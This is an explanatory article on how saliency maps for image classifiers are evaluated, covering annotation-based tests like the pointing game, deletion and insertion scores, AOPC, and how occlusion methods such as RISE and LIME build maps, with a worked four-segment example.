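# Evaluating saliency explanations without human annotation: deletion, insertion and highest-impact-segment metrics

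## What makes a saliency map accurate?

A saliency map is an array of numbers that scores each pixel or region of an input by its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map over a photograph or a medical scan, with the warmest colours on the highest scores. Saliency maps are among the most popular tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. They are easy to produce and view, but their accuracy is much harder to judge. To judge it, researchers either compare the map with marks that a person has made on the image, or alter the image and record the model's output.

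The model is typically an image classifier, a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each category on a fixed list ("goldfish", "sports car"). The number for the category under explanation is the class score. Most work uses the softmax probability, which turns the network's raw outputs $z$ into positive values that sum to one:

$$f_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

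Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, prefer the softmax probability to the raw outputs because it is bounded and easier to interpret. However, the probability of a class can fall merely because the raw output for another class has risen.

Each saliency map is for one class, so a single image can have several. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran the network ResNet50 on a photograph of sheep and investigated why it also reported a cow. Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training data had too few black sheep.

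The benchmark in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) groups methods for producing saliency maps into four families. Gradient-based methods score each pixel by how steeply the class score changes as that pixel's value changes, which in the simplest version is $|\partial f_c / \partial x|$. Activation-based methods, the best known of which is Grad-CAM, take the grids of values that a late layer of the network computes, weight each grid by its average gradient for the class, and add them into one coarse heat map. Attention-based methods apply to transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how heavily each patch should draw on every other. These methods trace those weights from layer to layer. Occlusion methods hide part of the image, run the model again, and score the hidden part by the change in output, so they need no access to the network's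 internals. RISE (2018) does this with thousands of random masks.

Some methods score whole segments, which are connected image regions, instead of individual pixels. A segment is often a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels that an algorithm has grouped by colour and position. LIME, an occlusion method, hides superpixels in various combinations and fits a simple linear model to the resulting class scores, which gives each superpixel one weight. A superpixel that straddles an object and its background therefore gets only one score for both. Petsiuk and colleagues blame superpixels for the weaker maps they got from LIME. XRAI, which *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) puts in its own region-based family, starts from pixel-level gradient scores and then selects regions where those scores are dense.

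None of these methods guarantees an accurate map. A steep gradient shows that the output is sensitive to a pixel, and a strong activation shows that some layer responded there. As *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out, neither shows that the marked region contains enough evidence to produce the prediction.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Calling a saliency map "accurate" can mean that it is plausible or that it is faithful, and treating these as the same causes a good deal of confusion. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, which for a map means how well it matches what that person would consider important. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and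 it applies to images with little change.

Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's actual basis and acts on it. They also invent a system to show that even useful explanations can be unfaithful. It highlights random content words when the text model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

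*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two saliency maps of a network that recognizes hand signs. Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings, while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, gave compact maps that closely followed the fingers. The network also used the rest of the hand, so the Grad-CAM++ maps were incomplete, even though they look like the better explanation. When the researchers left only the Grad-CAM++ region visible, the model's confidence fell by 97.40% on average.

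A similar gap appears in breast MRI. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found that most of the class-specific methods they tried marked the lesion in malignant cases, but the effect of suppressing the marked patches differed substantially between methods. Their classifier was only moderately good (accuracy 0.57 over three classes), so the study provides limited evidence about stronger models. That limitation does not justify judging a map by whether it marks the lesion.

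### Tests that use a person's annotations

The best-known annotation test is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced. It starts with an image that contains a known object and a map for that object's class. The evaluator finds the single highest point on the map and counts a hit if it lies on an annotated instance of the object, and a miss otherwise. For each category,

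$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the final figure is the mean over categories. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, since some of the maps they compared were only seven cells across.

The pointing game is easy to run, but it is also easy to win on many images because photographers tend to put things in the middle. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues scored 69.5% by pointing at the centre of every image without consulting the model, while their best method scored 85.1%. On COCO, where scenes are more crowded, pointing at the centre scored 27.7%. Nishankar and colleagues found the same problem on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where a random point fell inside the object's bounding box 61% of the time.

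Overlap tests use more of the map than the pointing game does. The evaluator keeps the part of the map above some threshold, may draw the tightest box around it, and computes the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map's region and the annotated region divided by the total area they cover together. A value of 0.5 or more usually counts as a success. Overlap tests can reverse the pointing game's ranking. Of two versions of Zhang and colleagues' method, the one that was better at pointing (85.1% against 79.3%) had a much higher error rate on boxes (57.0% against 38.7%). It tended to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game but leaves much of the object uncovered. So annotation tests partly reward the shape of a map, regardless of how well it explains the model.

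An object's exact outline gives a stricter test than a box. Nishankar and colleagues measured the fraction of a map's total score that fell inside the outline, for the gradient and activation families. Grad-CAM on the transformer Swin-B scored a perfect 1.00 in the box version of the pointing game, but only 0.51 of its map's score lay inside the outline. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network, compared with 0.18 for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues correctly read this as poor localization, but the results don't show whether the 40% or more of the score outside the outline is error or whether the networks were using the background.

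### The car and the road

That ambiguity is central to Petsiuk and colleagues' case against annotation. If a classifier has learned to recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map of its "car" score must mark the road. An evaluator who scores that map against a box around the car will count the road as a mistake and prefer a map that marks only the car, even though that map misdescribes the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give grass and cows as another example, and call localization "merely a proxy for human explanation".

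For the sheep photograph, the model's output included "cow", and the map was useful because it traced this error to the black sheep. An annotator has no cow to outline in that picture, so the pointing game cannot score the map. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that an evaluation should cover wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that human labels bias the evaluation towards what the model should have used. They would also keep human judgement of explanations out of faithfulness tests, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

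The argument shows that a box test can penalise a correct map, but not how often this happens with ordinary networks. Plenty of classifiers presumably do rely on the object most of the time. Petsiuk and colleagues concede that if a model has learned to rely on objects, a good map should do well at the pointing game. On PASCAL VOC, their maps scored 87.33% with the network VGG16, ahead of every other method in their comparison, and 88.94% with ResNet50, behind an activation-based method at 90.60%. But interpreting these scores requires knowing beforehand that the model relies on objects, which is the kind of thing the map was meant to find out. Without that knowledge, a low score could mean that the map is wrong, or that it correctly shows the model relying on something other than the object.

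### Where annotation earns its cost

In some settings, researchers can identify the relevant region with more confidence, for example by building synthetic images in which only one part determines the label. If the map for an accurate model misses that part, the map is at least suspicious. Annotation is also informative alongside a test that doesn't use it. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the annotation-based pointing game with a test that alters the image and measures the classifier's response. If a map does well on the alteration test but badly on the pointing game, the classifier may have learned an effective cue that no person would have chosen. This is useful to know when debugging a model, and neither test would reveal it alone.

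When a saliency map is meant to help people, what they consider important is relevant to evaluating it. For *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten annotators per image to draw around the areas that best explained the named object, then combined the drawings into a graded mask for each of 1,100 photographs. A graded mask can give a dog's face more weight than its flank, which a plain outline cannot do. Mohseni and colleagues state that the benchmark assumes the explanation is faithful to the model and does not measure whether it is.

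A good score on automatic metrics also does not make a map useful. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, gave each of 166 participants maps from one of three methods and asked them to estimate how accurate a classifier was. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method, had the most favourable automatic scores, but Grad-CAM improved the participants' estimates the most. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Localization scores, which compare maps with annotated boxes, may not be a better guide to usefulness. Kares and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these scores also failed to indicate how well people could judge a model's predictions. Finding out whether a map helps its users requires testing it on users.

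### Changing what the map marks

Faithfulness can instead be tested by changing the input. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's decision. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-scoring parts should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-scoring parts should not. In the road example, hiding the road lowers the score for "car", which is evidence for the map that marked the road. This test needs no human-drawn boxes and works equally well when the model's prediction is wrong.

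Petsiuk and colleagues turned this idea into the deletion and insertion scores, which track the class score as pixels are removed from the image or added back in the order the map ranks them. Other tests hide whole segments. They have no settled common name, and "highest-impact-segment metrics" is a description.

Measuring the importance of part of an image by hiding it and recording the fall in class score assumes that the parts contribute more or less independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in the literature but do not endorse it. Suppose a network needs to detect only one of a car's two headlights. Hiding either headlight changes nothing, so a naive reader would conclude that neither matters. The altered image may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model could be responding more to the image's strangeness than to the missing evidence.

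Such doubts are hard to settle because there are almost no cases with a known right answer to check the test against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test is a proxy, and different proxies rest on different assumptions. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this difficulty the "Challenge of Unverifiability". A classifier's error can be measured because each test image has a label, but there is no such label for a saliency map, or for a quality score computed from one.

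Even synthetic images and expert annotations cannot fully establish what a network relied on, since it may have reached the intended label in a way its designers did not foresee. Hedström and colleagues argue that true labels for explanations would require perfect knowledge of the model. They can, however, check whether a quality score is reliable, meaning that it stays steady under trivial changes to the image or the model and shifts under disruptive ones. A score could pass both checks and still measure something other than faithfulness.

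## How are deletion and insertion scores computed?

Deletion and insertion descend from a test on handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) presented a method (LRP) that passes the class score back through a network, layer by layer, to give each pixel a positive or negative share of it. To check these shares, they flipped pixels between their two possible values in order of share and tracked the classifier's output. In one experiment, they computed the shares for the wrong class, 8, on images of a 3. As they flipped the pixels that counted most against an 8, the score for "3" fell sharply, and partway through the flipping, the classifier labeled the digit an 8.

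In the chest X-ray study *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation*, "pixel flipping" means setting pixels to zero for one explanation method and whole segments to zero for another.

### From pixels to regions

A colour photograph has no two-valued pixels to flip. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore generalised the test to region perturbation. The saliency map puts the regions of an image in order, $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, from most to least relevant. The evaluator overwrites $r_1$ and runs the classifier, then overwrites $r_2$ as well and runs it again, and so on:

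$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right)$$

Here $g$ is the operation that wipes out one region. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop from the original class score:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f_c(x^{(0)}) - f_c(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Samek and colleagues average this over all test images. A good ranking makes the class score fall early, so a higher AOPC is better.

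They filled each 9×9-pixel region with random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. One random fill might be unusually destructive, so they repeated the process ten times. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the metric using the expected drop in score over all possible fills. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) treats each segment, rather than a square, as one region, which allows a direct comparison with LIME.

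Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and compared each method with a random order. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections of photographs. All five authors had worked on LRP, though they argue that the test doesn't rely on the principle behind LRP. On one collection, SUN397, the curve for gradient-based maps lay below the random one.

AOPC depends on the number of perturbations. In *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021), it rose for the first 10 to 20 perturbations and then dipped. Each term in the average is the drop in class score from the untouched image, not from the previous step, so the average can dip only if the score has partly recovered. The paper instead attributes the dip to less important pixels, which cause smaller drops and dilute the average.

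### Two games with a mask

Region perturbation only removes things. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, added the opposite direction, although their main aim was to produce maps. They search for a mask $m$ with a value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) at each pixel, and write $\Phi(x;m)$ for the image after masking. In the "deletion game", the mask should remove as little as possible while making the class score collapse:

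$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The first term charges for every pixel removed, and $\lambda$ sets the price. In the "preservation game", the mask should keep as little as possible while holding the score up:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The two games can give different answers for the same image. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion generally gave sparser masks, because destroying the evidence for a class took fewer pixels than preserving it. That is a tendency of the networks it examined, and the worked example below shows the opposite.

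Fong and Vedaldi also compared finished maps. They kept the part of a map above a threshold, drew the tightest box around it, blurred the box, and recorded the class score. They repeated this over a range of thresholds to find the smallest box that suppressed the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The result depends on which target the evaluator picks. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, points out that an area under the curve summarises the results across all thresholds, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick a target.

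### The algorithms in the RISE paper

Petsiuk and colleagues give both algorithms in an appendix. Each takes a model, an image, a saliency map and a number $N$ of pixels to change per step. Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the model on the untouched image and record the class score $h_0$.
2. Set the $N$ highest-ranked pixels to zero.
3. Run the model again and record $h_1$.
4. Continue down the ranking, leaving earlier pixels at zero, until the whole image is zero. This takes $n$ steps.
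5. Plot $h_i$ against $i/n$, the fraction of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

With the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

To compute the insertion score, the evaluator starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, records its class score as $h_0$, and replaces the blurred pixels with the originals, $N$ at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The curve ends at the score of the original image, and the area under it is computed with the same formula as for deletion. (The printed algorithm takes $h_0$ from the original image instead of the blurred copy, which is evidently an error.) If the class score is a probability, both areas lie between 0 and 1. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

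Petsiuk and colleagues chose zeros for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch, and blur for insertion because it avoids sharp false edges. A pixel set to zero before preprocessing is black, but many pipelines subtract the average colour of the training images, and a pixel set to zero after that step has the average colour.

Read literally, the stopping rule ends the deletion loop once every pixel is zero. If the lowest-ranked pixels are already black, as in the margins of a scan, the loop ends early and $i/n$ no longer equals the fraction of the image removed. Dividing by the total number of pixels avoids this.

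### A worked example

Suppose an image has four segments of equal size, A, B, C and D. The class score is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, as when a network can recognize a car from either headlight. We assume that hiding a segment removes its evidence and has no other effect. Each curve has five points, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the image deleted or inserted.

For the ranking A, B, C, D, deletion first hides A. B is still visible, so the score stays at 0.9. Hiding B drops it to 0.1, where it remains. The deletion score is

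$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9}{2}+0.9+0.1+0.1+\frac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.40$$

Insertion starts at 0.1 with everything hidden and jumps to 0.9 as soon as A appears, which gives

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.1}{2}+0.9+0.9+0.9+\frac{0.9}{2}\right)=0.80$$

The same calculation for two other rankings, and for the average over all 24 possible rankings, gives:

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion score | Insertion curve | Insertion score |
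|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Random (average) | | 0.67 | | 0.67 |

The ranking C, D, A, B puts the two irrelevant segments first and does worse than chance on both metrics. The first two rankings differ only in their deletion scores. A, C, B, D wrongly puts C above B, but this doesn't affect the insertion score, because restoring A alone brings the model's score to 0.9 and restoring the other segments doesn't change it. B could even come last without lowering the insertion score. Insertion tests whether the marked parts are enough to produce the output, while deletion tests whether the output depends on them. In this example, the output is lost only once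 both A and B are removed.

If the model instead needs both A and B, both rankings get a deletion score of 0.20, because hiding A is enough to make the class score drop sharply. The insertion scores now differ, at 0.60 for A, B, C, D and 0.40 for A, C, B, D. An evaluator who reports only one of the two scores will therefore miss certain ranking errors. Which errors are missed depends on how the model combines its evidence, which is rarely known in advance.

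### Combining the two scores

*POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better. The three rankings above get 0.40, 0.20 and −0.40, which is a sensible order. But the difference alone doesn't show how well a map did on each metric. On VGG16, one of the paper's own methods scored 0.61 on insertion and 0.15 on deletion, and a rival, Zoom-CAM, scored 0.60 and 0.14, so both get 0.46.

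The gap between the two scores can be informative. In Englebert and colleagues' comparison, two gradient-based methods did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion. They interpret this to mean that the methods pick out pixels to which the output is highly sensitive, so removing them disrupts the prediction, but that these pixels alone are not enough to produce it. They also found that background context mattered more when they removed it than when they inserted it, and concluded that a single saliency map cannot properly reflect both kinds of importance.

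Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compute both curves by removing pixels. They hide the most influential pixels first for deletion, then start again and hide the least influential first. With a good map, the class score should stay high for as long as possible on the second curve. They call least-influential-first removal equivalent to insertion, which is true if both use the same replacement value. Hiding the bottom three of four segments then leaves the same picture as inserting the top one, so the two procedures pass through identical images in opposite order and give the same area under the curve. The equivalence fails for the original RISE settings, where deletion uses zeros and insertion uses blur.

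Their final measure, symmetric relevance gain, is the least-first score minus the most-first score. Its expected value for a random ranking is zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order. The two 0.67s in the table are an example. For ordinary insertion minus deletion, the expected value is zero only if both use the same replacement.

### Normalising and truncating the curve

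An image that starts with a class score of 0.5 will tend to get a lower deletion score than one that starts at 0.95, whatever the quality of the map. Some evaluators therefore rescale each curve before they compute its area. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, divide the deletion curve by its highest value, which turns the 0.40 of the first ranking into 0.44. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, fix both ends:

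$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{h_i - h_{\text{blurred}}}{h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{blurred}}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the class probability after step $i$, and the other two terms are the probabilities for the original and the fully blurred image. The denominator is kept at or above a tiny positive number, and the result is clipped to the range 0 to 1. In the worked example, with 0.1 as the score of the fully hidden image, the first ranking's deletion score would become 0.375 and its insertion score 0.875.

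Rescaling has side effects when the class score moves in the opposite direction from the one expected. Fong and Vedaldi blurred a truck's back bumper, which another method's map had marked as important, and the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Clipping would record that rise as no change. Dividing by the maximum would keep the rise but shrink the rest of the curve. If blurring the whole image barely lowers the score, the denominator in Martino and Tschiatschek's formula becomes so small that minor fluctuations can move the curve between 0 and 1.

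Another option is to stop early, say after the first 30% of the image. Samek and colleagues concentrated on the top of the ranking because the order of pixels ranked as unimportant matters little. Stopping early also avoids some very odd inputs, since the later images contain little of the original picture. Dividing the area up to a cut-off $\tau$ by $\tau$ keeps the result on the same scale as a full score.

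However, truncation can remove the informative part of the curve. In the four-segment example, deletion up to 30% gives 0.89 for A, B, C, D and 0.90 for both other rankings, even though one of them is the reverse of a sensible ranking. The 0.01 difference comes only from linear interpolation between the measurements at 25% and 50%. When a model has redundant evidence, its score may not drop until late in the deletion, and a truncated curve will not show the drop.

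### Step size, ties and model calls

Published scores with the same name can come from quite different procedures:

| Study | Steps | Replacement value | Summary of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | First 100 regions of 9×9 pixels | Random values | Average drop |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | $N$ pixels at a time | Zero for deletion, blur for insertion | Area under the curve |
| Englebert and colleagues | 224 steps of 224 pixels | Blur | Area under the curve |
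| Gomez and colleagues | One cell of the saliency map at a time | Zero for deletion, blur for insertion | Area after dividing by the maximum |
| Pihlgren and Främling | 10 images, from 0% to 100% hidden | Mean colour of the image | Average class score |

When there are few points, even the last column affects the score. Averaging the five deletion values for A, B, C, D gives 0.42, while the trapezoid rule gives 0.40, because a plain average gives the two endpoints full weight.

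Large steps can hide real differences. If the evaluator hides two segments at a time, the orders A, C, B, D and C, D, A, B both get a deletion score of 0.70, although single steps gave 0.60 and 0.80. Small steps require more model calls. A curve with $n$ steps needs $n+1$ calls, so a standard 224×224 image would need 50,177 calls at one pixel per step. Englebert and colleagues' setting needs 225 per curve, or roughly 900,000 for both curves over their 2,000 images, for each method and network. Pihlgren and Främling need only 20 per map, but they compared over 300 ways of producing maps, and the whole study took close to a billion calls, including those that produced the maps. Repeating random fills multiplies the number of calls. With 100 regions and ten repetitions, Samek and colleagues had about 1,000 altered images per photograph, and two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core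 workstation.

Ties are common in maps that score whole segments, since every pixel in a segment has the same value. Pihlgren and Främling break them in an arbitrary but fixed order, which makes the result repeatable, though the order can still affect it. Suppose a map gives A, B and C the same score and D a lower one. Its deletion score in the example is 0.40 if the software hides C third and 0.60 otherwise. Averaging over random tie-breaks gives 0.53. Evaluators can also hide tied pixels together, but the steps are then uneven.

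When a saliency map has negative scores, pixels can be ranked by signed or absolute value. Martino and Tschiatschek rank each pixel by the largest absolute value among its three colour channels, so strong evidence against the class ranks as high as strong evidence for it. Removing evidence against the class can raise the class score, which worsens the deletion score. Ranking by signed value would put those pixels last.

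### Which output, and for which class

Most of these studies plot the softmax probability, which keeps areas under the curve comparable across images but barely responds to changes in the model's raw outputs (the logits) when the model is very confident. With two classes, a lead of 10 in the logits gives a probability of 0.99995 and a lead of 5 still gives 0.993, so the lead can halve while the curve looks flat. Plotting a logit would show the change, but logits have no fixed range, so a few images with large values could dominate an average. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that their maps explain a logit while their deletion and insertion curves plot a probability. This mismatch could lower the score of a method that explains the logit correctly.

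Evaluators usually track the model's score for the class it predicted on the original image. Samek and colleagues note that this makes the test independent of labels. The class must stay fixed because the top prediction often changes as the image degrades, and a curve that switched to each new top class would stay high even as the score for the original class fell. If evaluators track the true class instead, its score may start near zero on images the model misclassifies, and almost any map then gets an excellent deletion score.

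### Uncertainty and the random ranking

The "±" after a score can mean different things. Petsiuk and colleagues report the standard deviation over three runs of RISE, which shows how much the result varies with the random masks. Martino and Tschiatschek report 95% bootstrap intervals, which they compute by redrawing the set of test images many times and recalculating the mean. These intervals show how much the result might vary with other images, which matters more for a claim that one method beats another. On ResNet-18, one of their own methods had a deletion score of 0.095 ± 0.006 and a rival, BlurIG, had 0.096 ± 0.007, a difference too small to rank them. Two methods can still differ reliably when their intervals overlap. Because all methods run on the same images, an interval for the image-by-image difference between two methods is more sensitive than separate intervals for each.

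A deletion score means little without a random ranking for comparison. In the four-segment example, a score of 0.60 is only slightly better than the 0.67 that chance gives. The random score also depends on the images. Samek and colleagues found a much smaller gap between real and random maps on cluttered scenes, where evidence is almost everywhere, than on photographs of objects. The random ranking should change the image in the same units as the map under test, because scattering single black pixels over a photograph alters it differently from blacking out a few compact segments, even if both cover the same area.

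## How do occlusion methods such as RISE produce a map?

Zeiler and Fergus proposed the first occlusion method for image classifiers in 2013. It slides a blank rectangle across the image and runs the model once at each position. The drop in the class score is taken as the importance of the covered area. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64×64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside a 224×224 image, it has 21 positions in each direction, so a map takes 441 runs of the model plus one on the untouched image.

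The right size for the occluding square depends on how large the important features are, which nobody knows beforehand. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out in *Believe The HiPe* that finding a good size may take many trials.

A more serious weakness comes from hiding only one place at a time. Write $v(S)$ for the class score when only the segments in the set $S$ are visible, and $D$ for the set of all segments. The importance of segment $i$ is then

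$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

In the earlier four-segment example, the class score is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding one segment at a time always leaves A or B visible, so the score never drops and every segment gets zero. The map is blank even though either A or B alone is enough for a score of 0.9.

Showing one segment at a time and scoring it by $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$ gives the right answer here, with 0.8 for A and B and zero for C and D. But if the score rises only when A and B are both visible, this method produces a blank map, while hiding one segment at a time works.

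### LIME's linear model

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, gets around this by hiding several superpixels at once and filling them with a fixed value such as grey. In the linear model that it fits to the resulting class scores, each visible superpixel adds a fixed amount $b_i$ to a starting value $b_0$:

$$\min_{b_0,\dots,b_d} \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i - v(S)\Big)^2 + \Omega(b)$$

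The weights $\pi(S)$ make some combinations count more than others, and the penalty $\Omega$ usually pushes small coefficients to zero. The fitted $b_i$ is the importance of superpixel $i$.

With all 16 combinations of the four segments, equal weights and no penalty, the fit gives 0.4 each to A and B, zero to C and D, and a starting value of 0.3. This describes the model poorly. It predicts a class score of 0.7 when only one of A and B is visible, where the true score is 0.9, and 1.1 when both are visible, which is impossible for a probability. The fit still ranks the segments correctly, and deletion and insertion use only the ranking.

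### RISE as a conditional average

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes part of the input, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. The sliding window, LIME for images and RISE all fill the hidden parts with a fixed value and examine the model's output for a single input, but they differ mainly in how they summarise the results.

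RISE's summary is an average. Let $M$ be a random mask with the value 1 at each pixel it keeps and 0 at each pixel it hides, and let $x \odot M$ be the image after multiplying each pixel by its mask value. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as the expected class score, given that the mask keeps that pixel:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_c(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

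If the model relies on a pixel, then masks that keep it should tend to produce high scores. Writing out the expectation over every possible mask $m$ gives

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m f_c(x \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M=m]$$

The factor $m(\lambda)$ drops every mask that hides the pixel, and the division corrects for how often masks keep it. There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws $N$ at random and estimates the sum:

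$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

The map is therefore a mean of the masks, each weighted by the class score the classifier gave the image under that mask. The classifier scores every class on each run, so one set of masks yields a map for every class.

Now suppose that RISE keeps each of the four segments half the time. Whenever a mask keeps A, the class score is 0.9, so A gets 0.9, and so does B. When a mask keeps C, the score depends on A and B. At least one of them is visible three times in four, which gives

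$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

D also gets 0.7. The order is right, but a reader who took the numbers literally would think C and D were nearly as important as A and B.

The 0.7 is the average class score over all masks. Call this average $\mu$ and the probability of keeping a segment $p$. If masks keep or hide segments independently, an irrelevant segment always gets $\mu$. The difference between the mean score with a segment visible and the mean score with it hidden would be more informative. This difference equals $(S-\mu)/(1-p)$, which is 0.4 for A and B and zero for C and D. With $p = 0.5$, it is the Banzhaf value, which cooperative game theorists use to measure what a player adds to a coalition. Covert and colleagues note that RISE comes close to this value but leaves out the masks that hide the segment. Since $\mu$ and $p$ are the same for every segment, $S$ and the difference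 give the same ranking.

| Method | A, B (either is enough) | C, D (either is enough) | A, B (both needed) | C, D (both needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one segment | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Show one segment | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit to all combinations | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| RISE, keep probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The linear fit and RISE rank the segments correctly in both cases, but the linear fit assigns them the same weights whether the model needs either A or B, or needs both. RISE's scores differ between the two cases, but only by a constant, which disappears when software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* criticizes masking methods more broadly for usually reducing their results to one score per region. A single score per region cannot show whether the model needs either region or both.

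### Making the masks

Hiding pixels independently would work badly. Scattered changes to single pixels can swing a network's output for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence in the picture, and a 224×224 image has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore build each mask from a small grid:

1. Draw a 7×7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
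2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells.
3. Crop a 224×224 window from it at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to one cell (32 pixels) in each direction.

The grid reduces the number of patterns to $2^{49}$, which is still about 560 trillion. But neighbouring pixels now have similar values in most masks, so a few thousand samples give a much better estimate than they would if each pixel were masked independently. The interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masks and makes the finished map smooth. It also gives the masks values between 0 and 1, so RISE dims many pixels without hiding them completely. The derivation assumes that a mask either keeps or hides each pixel, so it only approximates the real procedure.

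The random shift prevents the grid from appearing in the map. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, produced maps without it, and the grid lines remained visible even with smooth masks. The shift also reduces what he calls feature slicing. If a cell boundary cuts through an object, the model may recognize neither half, and both halves lose importance. Sakowicz demonstrated this on a photograph of several goldfish by placing a boundary across the fish with the highest score. A different fish then scored highest, although the photograph and the model were the same.

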